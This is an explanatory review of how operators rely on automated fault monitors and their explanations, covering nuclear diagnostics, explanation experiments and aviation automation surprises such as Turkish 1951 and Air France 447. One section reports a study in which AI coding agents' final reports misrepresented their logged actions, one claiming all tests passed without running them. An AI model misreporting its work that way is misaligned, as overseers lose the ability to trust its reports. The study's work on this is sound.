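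The value of other evidence is less certain, because none of these experiments varied it alone. The icing pilots could see whether their first response was working and change it if it wasn't. Wiczorek's students could not check anything, so after a yellow warning they had to guess, and they mostly guessed that nothing was wrong. A pilot who can compare airspeed with attitude and power has a better option than guessing, if the procedure for a low-confidence report includes that comparison.

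All of this assumes that confidence is low when the monitor is likely to be wrong. That won't hold in a common-cause failure if the monitor measures confidence by how closely its sensors agree. On the A321 out of Bilbao, the two frozen angle-of-attack sensors differed by only 0.4 degrees, so such a display would have shown high confidence in the two faulty sensors.

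## Do explanations help operators catch a wrong sensor diagnosis?

The technicians who advised the A321 crew suspected sensors 1 and 2 only after reviewing the individual values. If the fault message had included a reason, such as "unit 3 disagrees with units 1 and 2", the crew might have wondered sooner which units were wrong. They might also have taken the reason as proof that unit 3 had failed. Experiments with other kinds of automated advice suggest that this is a real risk.

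### How PRO-AID explains a diagnosis

Argonne National Laboratory develops PRO-AID, software that diagnoses faults in nuclear plants. It uses equations for how healthy equipment behaves, based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation relates readings from several sensors. If its two sides stop matching, at least one of those sensors, or the equipment they measure, must be faulty. A single mismatch doesn't show which, but each possible fault unbalances some equations and not others, so the pattern of mismatches can identify the fault.

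Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tested this on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. A heat exchanger in the loop passes heat from a hot stream of sodium to a cooler one, and the hot stream should lose as much heat as the cooler one gains. In an invented example, the hot stream cools from 300 to 200 °C while an equal flow on the other side warms from 180 to 280 °C. If the sensor at the hot stream's outlet reads 10 °C too high, the hot stream seems to cool by only 90 °C while the other warms by 100 °C.

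The facility's staff created this fault in the real loop by adding 10 °C to the output of the outlet sensor, TC 117. About a minute later, five of PRO-AID's checks showed a mismatch. The delay came from a statistical test that stops ordinary measurement noise from triggering a diagnosis. Two of the five checks used the same four temperature sensors, including TC 117. The other three each replaced one of the sensors other than TC 117 with a value calculated from other measurements. The mismatch remained whichever of those sensors PRO-AID replaced, so TC 117 could still be the faulty sensor. Another check, R4, showed no mismatch, and it is presumably the one that replaces TC 117.

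The checks share most of their sensors and physics, so five mismatches are not five separate pieces of evidence against the sensor, though they may sound like it. The useful evidence is the contrast between the checks that failed and the one that didn't.

The language model GPT-4 was used to explain the diagnosis in plain English, given the list of sensors, the mismatches and the rules linking them to faults. Its explanation correctly named TC 117 and listed the five checks with the sensors used in each. When the researchers asked why the other faults had been ruled out, its answer was that each would have produced a different pattern. That is true but gives an operator little to check. The list of excluded faults also went from F4 to F7. F6 was the diagnosis, but F5 was missing, and an operator might well have asked why.

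The model cited similar evidence for opposite conclusions about two sensors. For TC 117, it cited a sudden rise in the average and variability of the readings and a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread across frequencies, and concluded that there might be a fault. For TC 119, a healthy sensor, it also cited a rising average, rising variability and falling spectral entropy, but concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, and the change in TC 117 was more abrupt. But an operator could have used the explanation for TC 119 to argue that the sensor was faulty or that it was healthy.

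Dave and colleagues restricted the language model to information from PRO-AID and the plant because language models can invent facts. This does not help if PRO-AID's diagnosis is wrong, since the model would presumably explain it just as fluently as a correct one. According to Argonne, PRO-AID also automatically drops a sensor that it judges to have failed and rebuilds its calculated values from the rest. If it drops a healthy sensor, the rebuilt values may depend on the faulty one.

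### Reactor crews try it

The sodium test involved one correct diagnosis and no operators making decisions. An earlier project had presented PRO-AID to working crews from the Palo Verde nuclear plant. *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Vilim and Thomas, 2016) describes a scenario in which a temperature sensor fails low on a line that carries water out of the reactor's coolant circuit. The control system responds as if the water were too cold and cuts the cooling to its minimum. The water heats up, a second sensor detects this, and about a minute into the fault the automation shuts the line. With PRO-AID, the operator gets an alert after three seconds that identifies the failed sensor, and can then control the valve by hand and keep the line open. This timeline shows what the tool makes possible, but not how often crews kept the line open.

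*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) reports what three licensed crews, nine people in all, thought of prototypes they tried in a full-scale control room simulator in 2016 and 2017. In one scenario, PRO-AID detected a small coolant leak within 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would have taken 26 minutes. However, PRO-AID could not determine exactly where the problem was, or whether it was a leak or a blockage. In another scenario, it highlighted a pump seal leak too small to set off a plant alarm, and the crew confirmed the leak from pressure readings within two minutes.

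The operators mostly liked PRO-AID but wanted to see how it reached its diagnoses so that they could check them. They strongly preferred graphs of recent readings to written messages or single numbers. They also asked for a list of earlier faults, which Ulrich and colleagues thought would help them judge whether a new one was genuine. During the leak, they suggested that the highlighted components might distract from the most important reading, the reduced flow.

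A wrong diagnosis could make a crew concentrate on the wrong equipment and miss the real cause. Ulrich and colleagues responded to this concern by saying that an operator could quickly dismiss the warning, and that the display marked the suspect part among related readings so the operator could see it in context. The design is sensible, but the scenarios they describe tested correct diagnoses, so they provide no evidence that a crew would catch a wrong one. One prototype also replaced any reading diagnosed as false with an estimate and displayed a message saying so. If the diagnosis had identified the wrong sensor, the prototype would have replaced a good reading with a bad estimate.

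Ulrich and colleagues had so few operators that they relied on comments instead of performance statistics. Menser's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* quotes one of the project's researchers, who said the operators "really engaged and liked the idea of it". But people can like an explanation without making better decisions, and measuring those decisions requires some care.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

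Suppose an operator makes a judgement, sees the automation's advice, and then makes a final decision. If the two disagree at first, the operator can go wrong by rejecting right advice or by abandoning a correct judgement for wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for a pair of measures that keep these errors apart:

RAIR = switches to right advice / (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

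RSR = correct judgements kept / (correct judgements kept + correct judgements abandoned)

Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often an operator who disagrees with a monitor gives way when the monitor is right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) measures how often the operator holds firm when the operator is right. If they disagree 15 times, and the operator gives way in six of the ten cases where the monitor is right, RAIR is 0.6. If the operator is right in the other five and holds firm in four, RSR is 0.8. Someone who always gives way has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong should raise at least one measure without lowering the other.

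Both measures leave out every case in which the operator and the automation agreed at first. That is reasonable for studying disagreement, but a good explanation of a sensor fault should lead operators to reject a wrong diagnosis they initially accepted, and the measures exclude those cases. Raees and Papangelis note that there is still little research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

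### The drone experiment

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on explanations in words. The monitor was a classifier that searches a drone's network traffic and flight data for signs of an attack, such as spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals. Although this is not quite a sensor monitor, the person using it must similarly decide whether to believe software that reports something wrong with the drone's data.

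The 57 participants, split evenly into three groups, audited the same 20 alerts after the event. Nguyen and colleagues chose the alerts so that the classifier's verdict was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included both high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts, and some of the wrong verdicts had high confidence, so that participants could not rely on confidence alone.

One group saw only the verdict. The second also had a dashboard with separate panels showing which measurements had contributed most to the verdict, how the probability of an attack changed with each measurement, and what change in the data would have reversed the verdict. The dashboard also let participants alter the values and see the effect. The third group could get the same kinds of explanation by asking questions in a chat, where the language model Llama 3.1 summarised the results in prose. The researchers recorded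 each participant's decision before and after using the interface.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the verdict | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Right verdicts accepted, of 14 (estimated) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 6 (estimated) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

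Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the chat group did barely better than the 0.70 a participant would have scored by accepting all 20 verdicts without checking. The share of correct judgements that participants kept when the advice was wrong fell from 0.57 with no explanation to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat.

The last two rows of the table show where the accuracy came from. They follow from the agreement and accuracy figures, assuming that rejecting a wrong verdict counted as a correct decision. The dashboard group accepted more of the right verdicts and just as many of the wrong ones, about four of the six. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same result when they showed students an adviser's reasoning. The chat group accepted slightly more of the wrong verdicts.

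RSR halved with the dashboard, but participants accepted the same number of wrong verdicts. The dashboard may have led some participants to abandon correct judgements and led others, who had first agreed with a wrong verdict, to correct their mistake. RSR counts only the first group. If so, the dashboard was better at exposing errors than its RSR suggests, though not good enough to reduce the total number of wrong verdicts accepted.

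The figures are less reliable than they look. There were only six wrong verdicts, and RSR counts only those where the participant had first judged the alert correctly, so many individual scores must depend on one or two alerts. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups but report no separate test of the dashboard against the chat. Their test statistics for RAIR and RSR also seem too large for 57 people with such widely spread scores. By a rough recalculation from the paper's averages and spreads, the fall in RSR would still be significant, but the rise in RAIR would not.

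Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but there is no evidence that they worked as drone operators. An operator might recognise strange flight data more easily but find a chart of the classifier's inputs harder to read. The participants also worked on past incidents, not on a drone in flight.

Participants' ratings barely reflected the problem. Average trust was 4.23 for the chat and 4.20 for the dashboard, and participants rated the chat's explanations as slightly more useful and clearer. A designer who only asked people which interface they preferred would probably have chosen the chat.

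### Is it only drones?

Explanations have had similar effects on other tasks. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but to an RSR between 1 and 25 per cent lower than with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made no real difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one). They still raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, because people followed more of the right advice.

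In a 2026 study of skin disease diagnosis, wrong advice from an AI did more damage when a language model explained it. According to DHInsights, the explanations improved the accuracy of people without medical training by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with the explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the answer alone.

Whether such explanations do more good than harm therefore depends on how often the automation is wrong. As a rough illustration, if these figures are treated as percentage points and the answer alone gives no benefit when it is right (an assumption that favours the explanation), the explanation adds 13.4 points when the AI is right and takes away a further 6.5 when it is wrong. It then helps on average unless the AI is wrong more than about two-thirds of the time. But this average treats all errors as equally harmful.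 If following a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanation does more harm than good once the AI is wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time.

Expertise may offer some protection, which is the headline result of the same study in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), explanations in words caused significant over-reliance even among 85 healthcare practitioners who examined chest X-rays with an AI's help.

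### Spacecraft faults

Two experiments on spacecraft are more encouraging. In the first, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person did one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, they performed better, understood the situation better, and reported more confidence and trust.

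The agent's accuracy affected how well people performed and how confident they were, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. If their trust had been calibrated, people who worked with the least accurate agent would have trusted it less. Each person worked with an agent at only one level of accuracy, which left about ten people in each group and gave them no other agent for comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. Still, explanations raised trust and inaccuracy did not measurably lower it, which is a concern.

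In the second experiment, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*) compared two levels of explanation from the agent. Basic explanations described in words how likely each diagnosis was, while advanced ones gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. That makes sense, because a person choosing between several plausible faults needs to know how they differ. The advanced explanations changed both the numbers and the justifications, so the result does not show which of them helped.

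In both studies, people could have performed better because they accepted more correct diagnoses, as seems to have happened in the drone experiment. An agent's advice can also be uncertain without being wrong, while dangerous sensor failures often involve a monitor that is wrong but reports no uncertainty.

### Evidence that an operator can check

In the invented aircraft described earlier, airspeed sensors A and B have frozen while C is correct. The monitor rejects C and displays the explanation that C is 10.7 knots from the mean, while A and B agree. This explanation is true, but it would be equally true if C had drifted and A and B were correct, so reading it gives a pilot no better chance of catching the mistake. It may well make the pilot more certain that the monitor is right.

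Now suppose the explanation includes a graph of the last few minutes. A and B are perfectly flat throughout, but C has fallen steadily since the pilot reduced power two minutes ago. The pilot can check the nose attitude and engine power and see that the aircraft should have slowed down. If C had drifted while the aircraft held its speed, the graph would show no cut in power. The graph helps because it would look different in the two cases. If every diagnosis, right or wrong, comes with a fluent paragraph, the paragraph's presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the pilot's mind.

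The chest X-ray study fits this account, since over-reliance on written explanations decreased when the practitioners also saw maps of which parts of the image had influenced the AI. A written reason can sound plausible whatever the X-ray shows, but a clinician can object if the map highlights a patch of healthy lung. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying more. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

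A monitor with access to the graph should often use it to get the diagnosis right in the first place. Explanations are most useful when the operator knows something that the monitor doesn't. For example, a pilot who has just climbed through icing has good reason to doubt a diagnosis if the explanation shows that the monitor only counted votes. In that case, the explanation does more than persuade, because it helps the pilot judge the diagnosis.

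But the operator still has to look at the data and know what would count against the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making users match the AI's claim to a specific trend in the data before they can confirm it.

The evidence in an explanation can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested two common methods for estimating which inputs determined a classifier's output, using simulated faults in thrusters and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Both methods identified the right inputs when faults were severe, but did worse when faults were subtle or the classifier was poor, which is when an operator would most need help spotting an error. PRO-AID has an advantage because its explanations are based on physical relations that an engineer can verify, such as a heat balance.

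Designers of nuclear control rooms are trying to put more of this evidence on the screen. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that lists several possible diagnoses with the variables behind them and how those variables are changing. It also shows whether a faulty instrument could be producing the symptoms, which could prompt an operator to question the diagnosis. Their paper covers only the design. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, warn that plant staff using chat assistants may draw wrong conclusions if they don't notice that an answer is invented. Their experiments on how people use such answers were still under way.

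### When an agent reports on its own work

Checking is harder when the same software does the work and writes the only account people normally read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared AI agents' final reports with separate logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions of writing software for real developers. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and reports referred to only about one action in eleven on average. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Reports were almost as sparse in sessions that needed no later correction, so a sparse report did not indicate a problem. The more an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported that all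 tests had passed, but according to the log it had only searched the test files and never run them. These were coding agents, and nobody has shown that a diagnostic agent in a control room would behave the same way. But if such an agent reported that it had cross-checked a sensor, the operator would need a separate log to find out whether it had.

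## How does a bad sensor lead to an automation surprise?

An operator can question an explanation only if the automation gives one. In many incidents, the first sign of a bad sensor is that the aircraft slows down, dives or switches off its autopilot, and the crew have to infer the cause from that behaviour.

Such events are called automation surprises, an idea Sarter, Woods and Billings set out in 1997. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter apply the term to any situation in which the autoflight system surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. They illustrate it with questions pilots ask, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?", extending a list by Earl Wiener.

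According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise begins when the crew's understanding of what the automation is doing stops matching what it is actually doing. The crew rarely notices this from the displays. They usually notice when the aircraft does something visibly wrong, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover.

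Automation surprises often involve mode errors, but they can also happen without them. A mode is one of the automation's ways of working, such as holding a speed or following a descent path. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. On some autopilots, the same knob sets an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another, so a pilot who forgets which mode is active can ask for a gentle descent and get a steep one. Automation can also change modes by itself in response to a sensor reading, which can surprise a crew that hasn't touched the wrong control.

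Startle is a person's reaction to something sudden, such as a loud bang. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, a survey of 239 airline pilots, describes startle and surprise as "cognitive-emotional responses" that may impair performance for a while. An automation surprise is an event that may or may not startle anyone. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud alarm might startle the pilot, but a slow loss of airspeed probably won't. An equipment failure alone is not an automation surprise. If an altimeter goes blank and the pilot knows which functions will stop working, the automation does nothing unexpected.

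### From the sensor to the surprise

When a sensor starts giving wrong readings, the automation can use them, reject them or switch to another source. Each response can change what the aircraft does:

| Response to the bad reading | What changes | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | A mode or protection starts at the wrong time | Thrust drops, or the nose goes down |
| Rejects it | Functions that need the reading shut down | The autopilot disconnects, or a warning stops |
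| Switches to another source | The function continues, perhaps less accurately | Possibly nothing until much later |

The A321 out of Bilbao dived because its computers used two frozen readings. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation used a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The last row describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its navigation system switched from satellite positions to estimated ones.

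The operator sees the automation's behaviour and has to guess its cause, although many causes can produce the same behaviour. If the thrust drops, the aircraft may be slowing down as planned, an engine may have failed, or the automation may have entered the wrong mode. Woods and Sarter argue that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and the feedback about what it is doing is weak. A bad sensor easily creates the first condition, because a false reading can trigger an action nobody asked for. It can also weaken the feedback if the display uses the same reading.

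### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. This account comes from the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet. It labelled this reading valid, so no fault flag appeared and the automation did not switch to the right altimeter.

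The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the right altimeter and had the correct height. But the autothrottle, which sets engine power, used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. This was left over from an older 737 design that gave priority to the captain's side. Below 27 feet with the flaps set for landing, the autothrottle goes into a mode that cuts the engines to idle for touchdown. The left altimeter read −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet, so the autothrottle went into this mode. Meanwhile the autopilot kept the aircraft on the descent path by steadily raising the nose as the speed fell.

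The signs available to the crew changed as the approach went on:

| Time before the stall warning | What the crew could see or hear | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| From about 10 minutes | Landing gear warnings, and at times −8 feet on the captain's display | The left altimeter is wrong |
| About 90 seconds | The word RETARD on both displays, and thrust at idle | The autothrottle is in its landing mode, or the aircraft is just slowing down as planned |
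| 24 seconds | Speed falling below the selected 144 knots | The autothrottle is no longer holding the speed |
| Later in those 24 seconds | The frame round the speed flashing at 126 knots, and the nose unusually high | The aircraft is getting dangerously slow |

The crew did make the inference in the first row. The captain said "radio altimeter" after an early gear warning, and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing the training flight, later remarked that the altimeter had failed. But they could not infer that the failure affected the engines, because nothing in their manuals or training connected the left altimeter with the autothrottle. Since the right autopilot was flying, they also had reason to think that a fault on the left side was harmless. The Dutch Safety Board calls the result an automation surprise.

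Idle thrust also looked normal at first. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it was above the descent path and had to lose both height and speed. For about a minute, the faulty autothrottle command was what the crew would have wanted anyway, and only the word RETARD was out of place. When the speed fell below 144 knots, they were still working through the landing checklist, which they should have finished by 1,000 feet. Their behaviour in these 24 seconds fits well with the complacency experiments, which found that people check automation poorly when other tasks need action.

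The stall warning, a shaking of the control column, began at 460 feet. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle, still in landing mode because of the same bad reading, pulled the levers back to idle, surprising the crew again when they had the least time to respond. Nine seconds after the warning started, the crew pushed the levers fully forward, but the engines needed almost four more seconds to reach full thrust. The aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

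Other crews coped with the same fault. It had occurred on this aircraft on each of the two days before the crash, and investigators learned of four similar cases on later flights. All six flights landed safely after their crews disconnected the autothrottle, in most cases along with an autopilot. In the four later cases, the aircraft were already settled on the descent path, so a drop to idle would have looked wrong straight away. This suggests that the timing of the fault made a large difference, although some of those crews may have been watching for it because Boeing had sent airlines a notice about the crash on 4 March.

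In 2004, Boeing reviewed two earlier cases and decided they were not a safety problem because pilots would have enough warnings to step in. It did publish a restriction on using the autothrottle for landing with a faulty altimeter, but the restriction was in a guide that crews consult before departure, and this altimeter seemed to be working then.

From 2006, newer 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. On the Turkish aircraft they differed by about 2,000 feet. Comparing two altimeters cannot show which one is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough not to cut engine power. But the software did not work with the older autothrottle on this aircraft, and tests after the crash showed that it could not always prevent the problem even where it was installed.

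### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked its pitot probes. Here the automation openly rejected the bad readings. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which has fewer protections.

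The crew recognised part of the problem quickly. The speed on the left display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60 in a few seconds, faster than any airliner in cruise can slow down. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds". He also noticed the loss of protections. But neither pilot connected the lost speeds with the procedure for that failure.

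The flying pilot had meanwhile pulled the nose up to 11 degrees, compared with 2.5 degrees in cruise, and the aircraft was climbing. Pitch and altitude readings did not depend on the blocked probes, so the crew could infer from them that the aircraft was losing speed as it climbed. The other co-pilot saw the climb and asked several times to descend. The nose came down to about 6 degrees, but the aircraft had already lost about 50 knots.

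Then the stall warning sounded, and it continued for 54 seconds while the flying pilot kept making nose-up inputs. The warning depends mainly on angle of attack, which the sensors were still measuring, so pilots who knew how it worked had good reason to believe it, though a crew that had just seen its airspeeds fail might well suspect a false alarm. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three displayed airspeeds agreed again, at 185 knots. The icing had corrupted the displayed speeds for around a minute at most, and the aircraft took about another three minutes to reach the sea.

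The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit just before the warning stopped. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, a reprint of an early note on the investigation, explains that the warning stopped because the systems treat angle-of-attack values as invalid and ignore them when measured speed is below 60 knots. The measured speed was far below the real airspeed because air was reaching the pitot probes at such a steep angle.

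This turned the warning upside down:

| Flying pilot's action | Measured speed | Angle-of-attack values | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the nose up | Below 60 knots | Ignored | Silent |
| Lowers the nose | Above 60 knots | Used | Sounds |

About half a minute after the warning stopped, the flying pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the warning came back. An operator who judges an action by whether the alarm stops would conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake, although it was the only way out of the stall. The sequence does not establish that the pilot reasoned this way, but it shows how a sensible-looking validity check can make the absence of a warning misleading, since this check removed the warning when the stall was deepest.

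The captain still had evidence that pointed strongly to a stall, since the nose was up, the engines were close to full power, and the altitude was dropping fast. But he had no valid airspeed and no stall warning, and neither co-pilot told him the plane was stalling. One said "I have no more displays". AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the A330 does not show pilots the angle of attack directly, and that this crew never mentioned the stall warning. The crew had not responded correctly while the warning was sounding, so it would be wrong to blame the accident mainly on its disappearance.

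The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Crews reported these events afterwards, so the blocked probes alone did not make a crash inevitable.

### The Superjet that would not climb

A more recent crash combined a bad sensor with a mistaken diagnosis. On 12 July 2024, a Gazpromavia Superjet 100 left a maintenance base at Lukhovitsy for Moscow with three crew and no passengers. About six minutes later, it dived into a forest, killing everyone on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024) page, since updated, reports that investigators finished the investigation in July 2025. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024* gives a detailed English account of their findings.

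During workshop maintenance, mechanics had swapped the mounting plates of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, so both main air data systems gave angles that were too high. This was a common-cause failure, like the frozen sensors at Bilbao.

The crew's first clue was misleading. As the flaps retracted after take-off, airspeed disagreement messages appeared. The pilots compared the speeds on their two displays, found them the same and continued. The messages cleared and returned about 20 times as the difference between the aircraft's three air data sources rose above and fell below a threshold. The matching speeds did not rule out a disagreement with the third source and gave no information about angle of attack.

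A better check would have been to compare the angle of attack with the angle of the nose above the horizon, since the two are roughly equal in steady level flight. The Superjet was level at about 5,000 feet with its nose 5 to 6 degrees up, while the recorded angle of attack was 10 to 11 degrees. A monitor that compared the two would have found an error of around 5 degrees before anything serious happened. Whether the pilots could have made this comparison themselves depends on what their displays showed.

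When the crew retracted the last of the flaps and selected a climb, the aircraft descended instead, because its stall protection was reacting to the false angle of attack. The first officer pulled back on the sidestick, which disconnected the autopilot, and the captain took over. He managed to stop the descent at 270 knots, because a faster aircraft can fly at a lower angle of attack and so stay within the protection's limit. The captain then announced "unreliable speed", and the first officer agreed. They had mistaken an angle-of-attack fault for an airspeed fault, the reverse of the Perth crew's mistake. The alerts had misled both crews.

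As the speed rose past the limit of 308 knots, another protection came on. It commanded the nose up and extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag. The speed brakes also reduced lift, so the aircraft needed a higher angle of attack to stay level, which the stall protection prevented. The aircraft pitched down while the captain held the stick fully back. In the last recorded data, it was descending at 17,000 feet a minute.

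The pilots were pulling up, but the aircraft was diving. They could infer that something was overriding them, but they had no procedure for this failure. The investigators concluded that uncertainty about the situation had led the crew to exceed the speed limit. On a flight before the maintenance, when only one angle-of-attack reading was wrong, a different crew had switched to the third air data source and landed safely. The manufacturer has since added guidance for pilots to the Superjet's emergency procedures.

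### How common are automation surprises?

Accidents are a poor guide to how often crews are surprised, because most surprises end harmlessly. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA (Sarter and Woods, 1993), combined pilots' operating experience with an experiment on how well pilots understood and tracked the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Woods and Sarter later described the evidence from this line of research as a "funnel". Researchers see many breakdowns between pilots and automation when they watch crews in full simulations. The same breakdowns happen occasionally on real flights, usually without consequences, and contribute to a small number of accidents.

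In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, which makes roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Fewer than one in ten surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and only one pilot described an event that had damaged the aircraft. These figures depend on memory, and pilots probably forget many small surprises.

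Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of safety reports from airline crews for 2012 and found 558 that mentioned automation, including 234 in which it had surprised the crew. More than half of these surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions. In 64 per cent of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 20 per cent, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the pilots did or at the same time.

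Bad sensors caused only a small share of the surprises. Of the 213 with an identifiable trigger, pilots' own actions set off 66 per cent, often while they were reprogramming the route to follow an air traffic control instruction. The autoflight system set off 16 per cent, and other aircraft systems, which would include sensors, set off 8 per cent, or about 17 events. Six of those were autopilot disconnections. Trippe and Mauro could rarely confirm a technical fault, though, because pilots seldom wrote down what maintenance staff found.

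Such databases also miss events that crews don't report. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its pilots in 2008, and none mentioned radio altimeter problems or the autothrottle's landing mode during an approach. Flight recordings showed that wrong altimeter readings were several times as common as pilots' reports of them, both at Turkish Airlines and elsewhere. The pilots in the two incidents shortly before the crash didn't file reports because nobody could reproduce the fault on the ground and it didn't recur on their return flights. Sensor-related surprises may therefore be especially easy to undercount.

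### Why are crews surprised?

Researchers disagree about whether to blame people's trust, their knowledge or the displays. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, too much trust makes operators pay less attention, so they miss what the automation is doing. Rankin, Woltjer and Field described surprise as part of ordinary sense-making. In their account, pilots constantly fit what they see into their current understanding of the flight, and they are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore.

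*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) compared the two models using answers from the same 200 Dutch pilots. Of the 180 who described a surprise, 59 per cent said their trust in the automation had not changed. Of those who said how they had discovered the problem, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, and most of the others had learned of it from an alert or a colleague. From a list of causes, 63 per cent chose a system malfunction, 24 per cent a wrong manual input and 19 per cent a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. The paper concludes that sense-making fits the data better than over-trust.

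This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots can only report surprises that somebody noticed, so the survey misses cases where an inattentive crew noticed nothing. If pilots adjust their trust slowly, one odd event among hundreds of normal flights would not change it much under either model. The paper also treats "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. That inference may often be right, but the Turkish and Superjet crews would have been correct to report a malfunction.

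The paper also understates how often pilots blamed over-trust. It says that over-trust was a cause in only 12 per cent of cases, but this is 38 mentions out of the 315 causes that pilots ticked. Those 38 mentions are 21 per cent of the 180 surprises, the total the paper uses for its malfunction figure. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

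*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, provides better evidence of gaps in knowledge. Its questionnaire asked airline pilots to explain why automation that was working properly had done something unexpected, and received 178 usable replies. In one scenario, the aircraft flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway because it was turning too late and too fast, which can also happen to a pilot flying by hand. For this scenario, 83 per cent gave only acceptable explanations. The figure was 49 per cent when the aircraft did not respond to a new altitude setting because it was already levelling off for the old one. Only 21 per cent could explain why the aircraft missed altitude limits in a programmed descent.

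Captains did not do measurably better than first officers, although they had on average more than four times as many flying hours. This suggests that pilots do not simply pick up this knowledge on the job. Pilots answered the questionnaire without seeing any instruments, so they might have done better in a cockpit. But every sensor in these scenarios was healthy, and a pilot with a bad sensor has to know both how the automation works and what it will do with a false reading.

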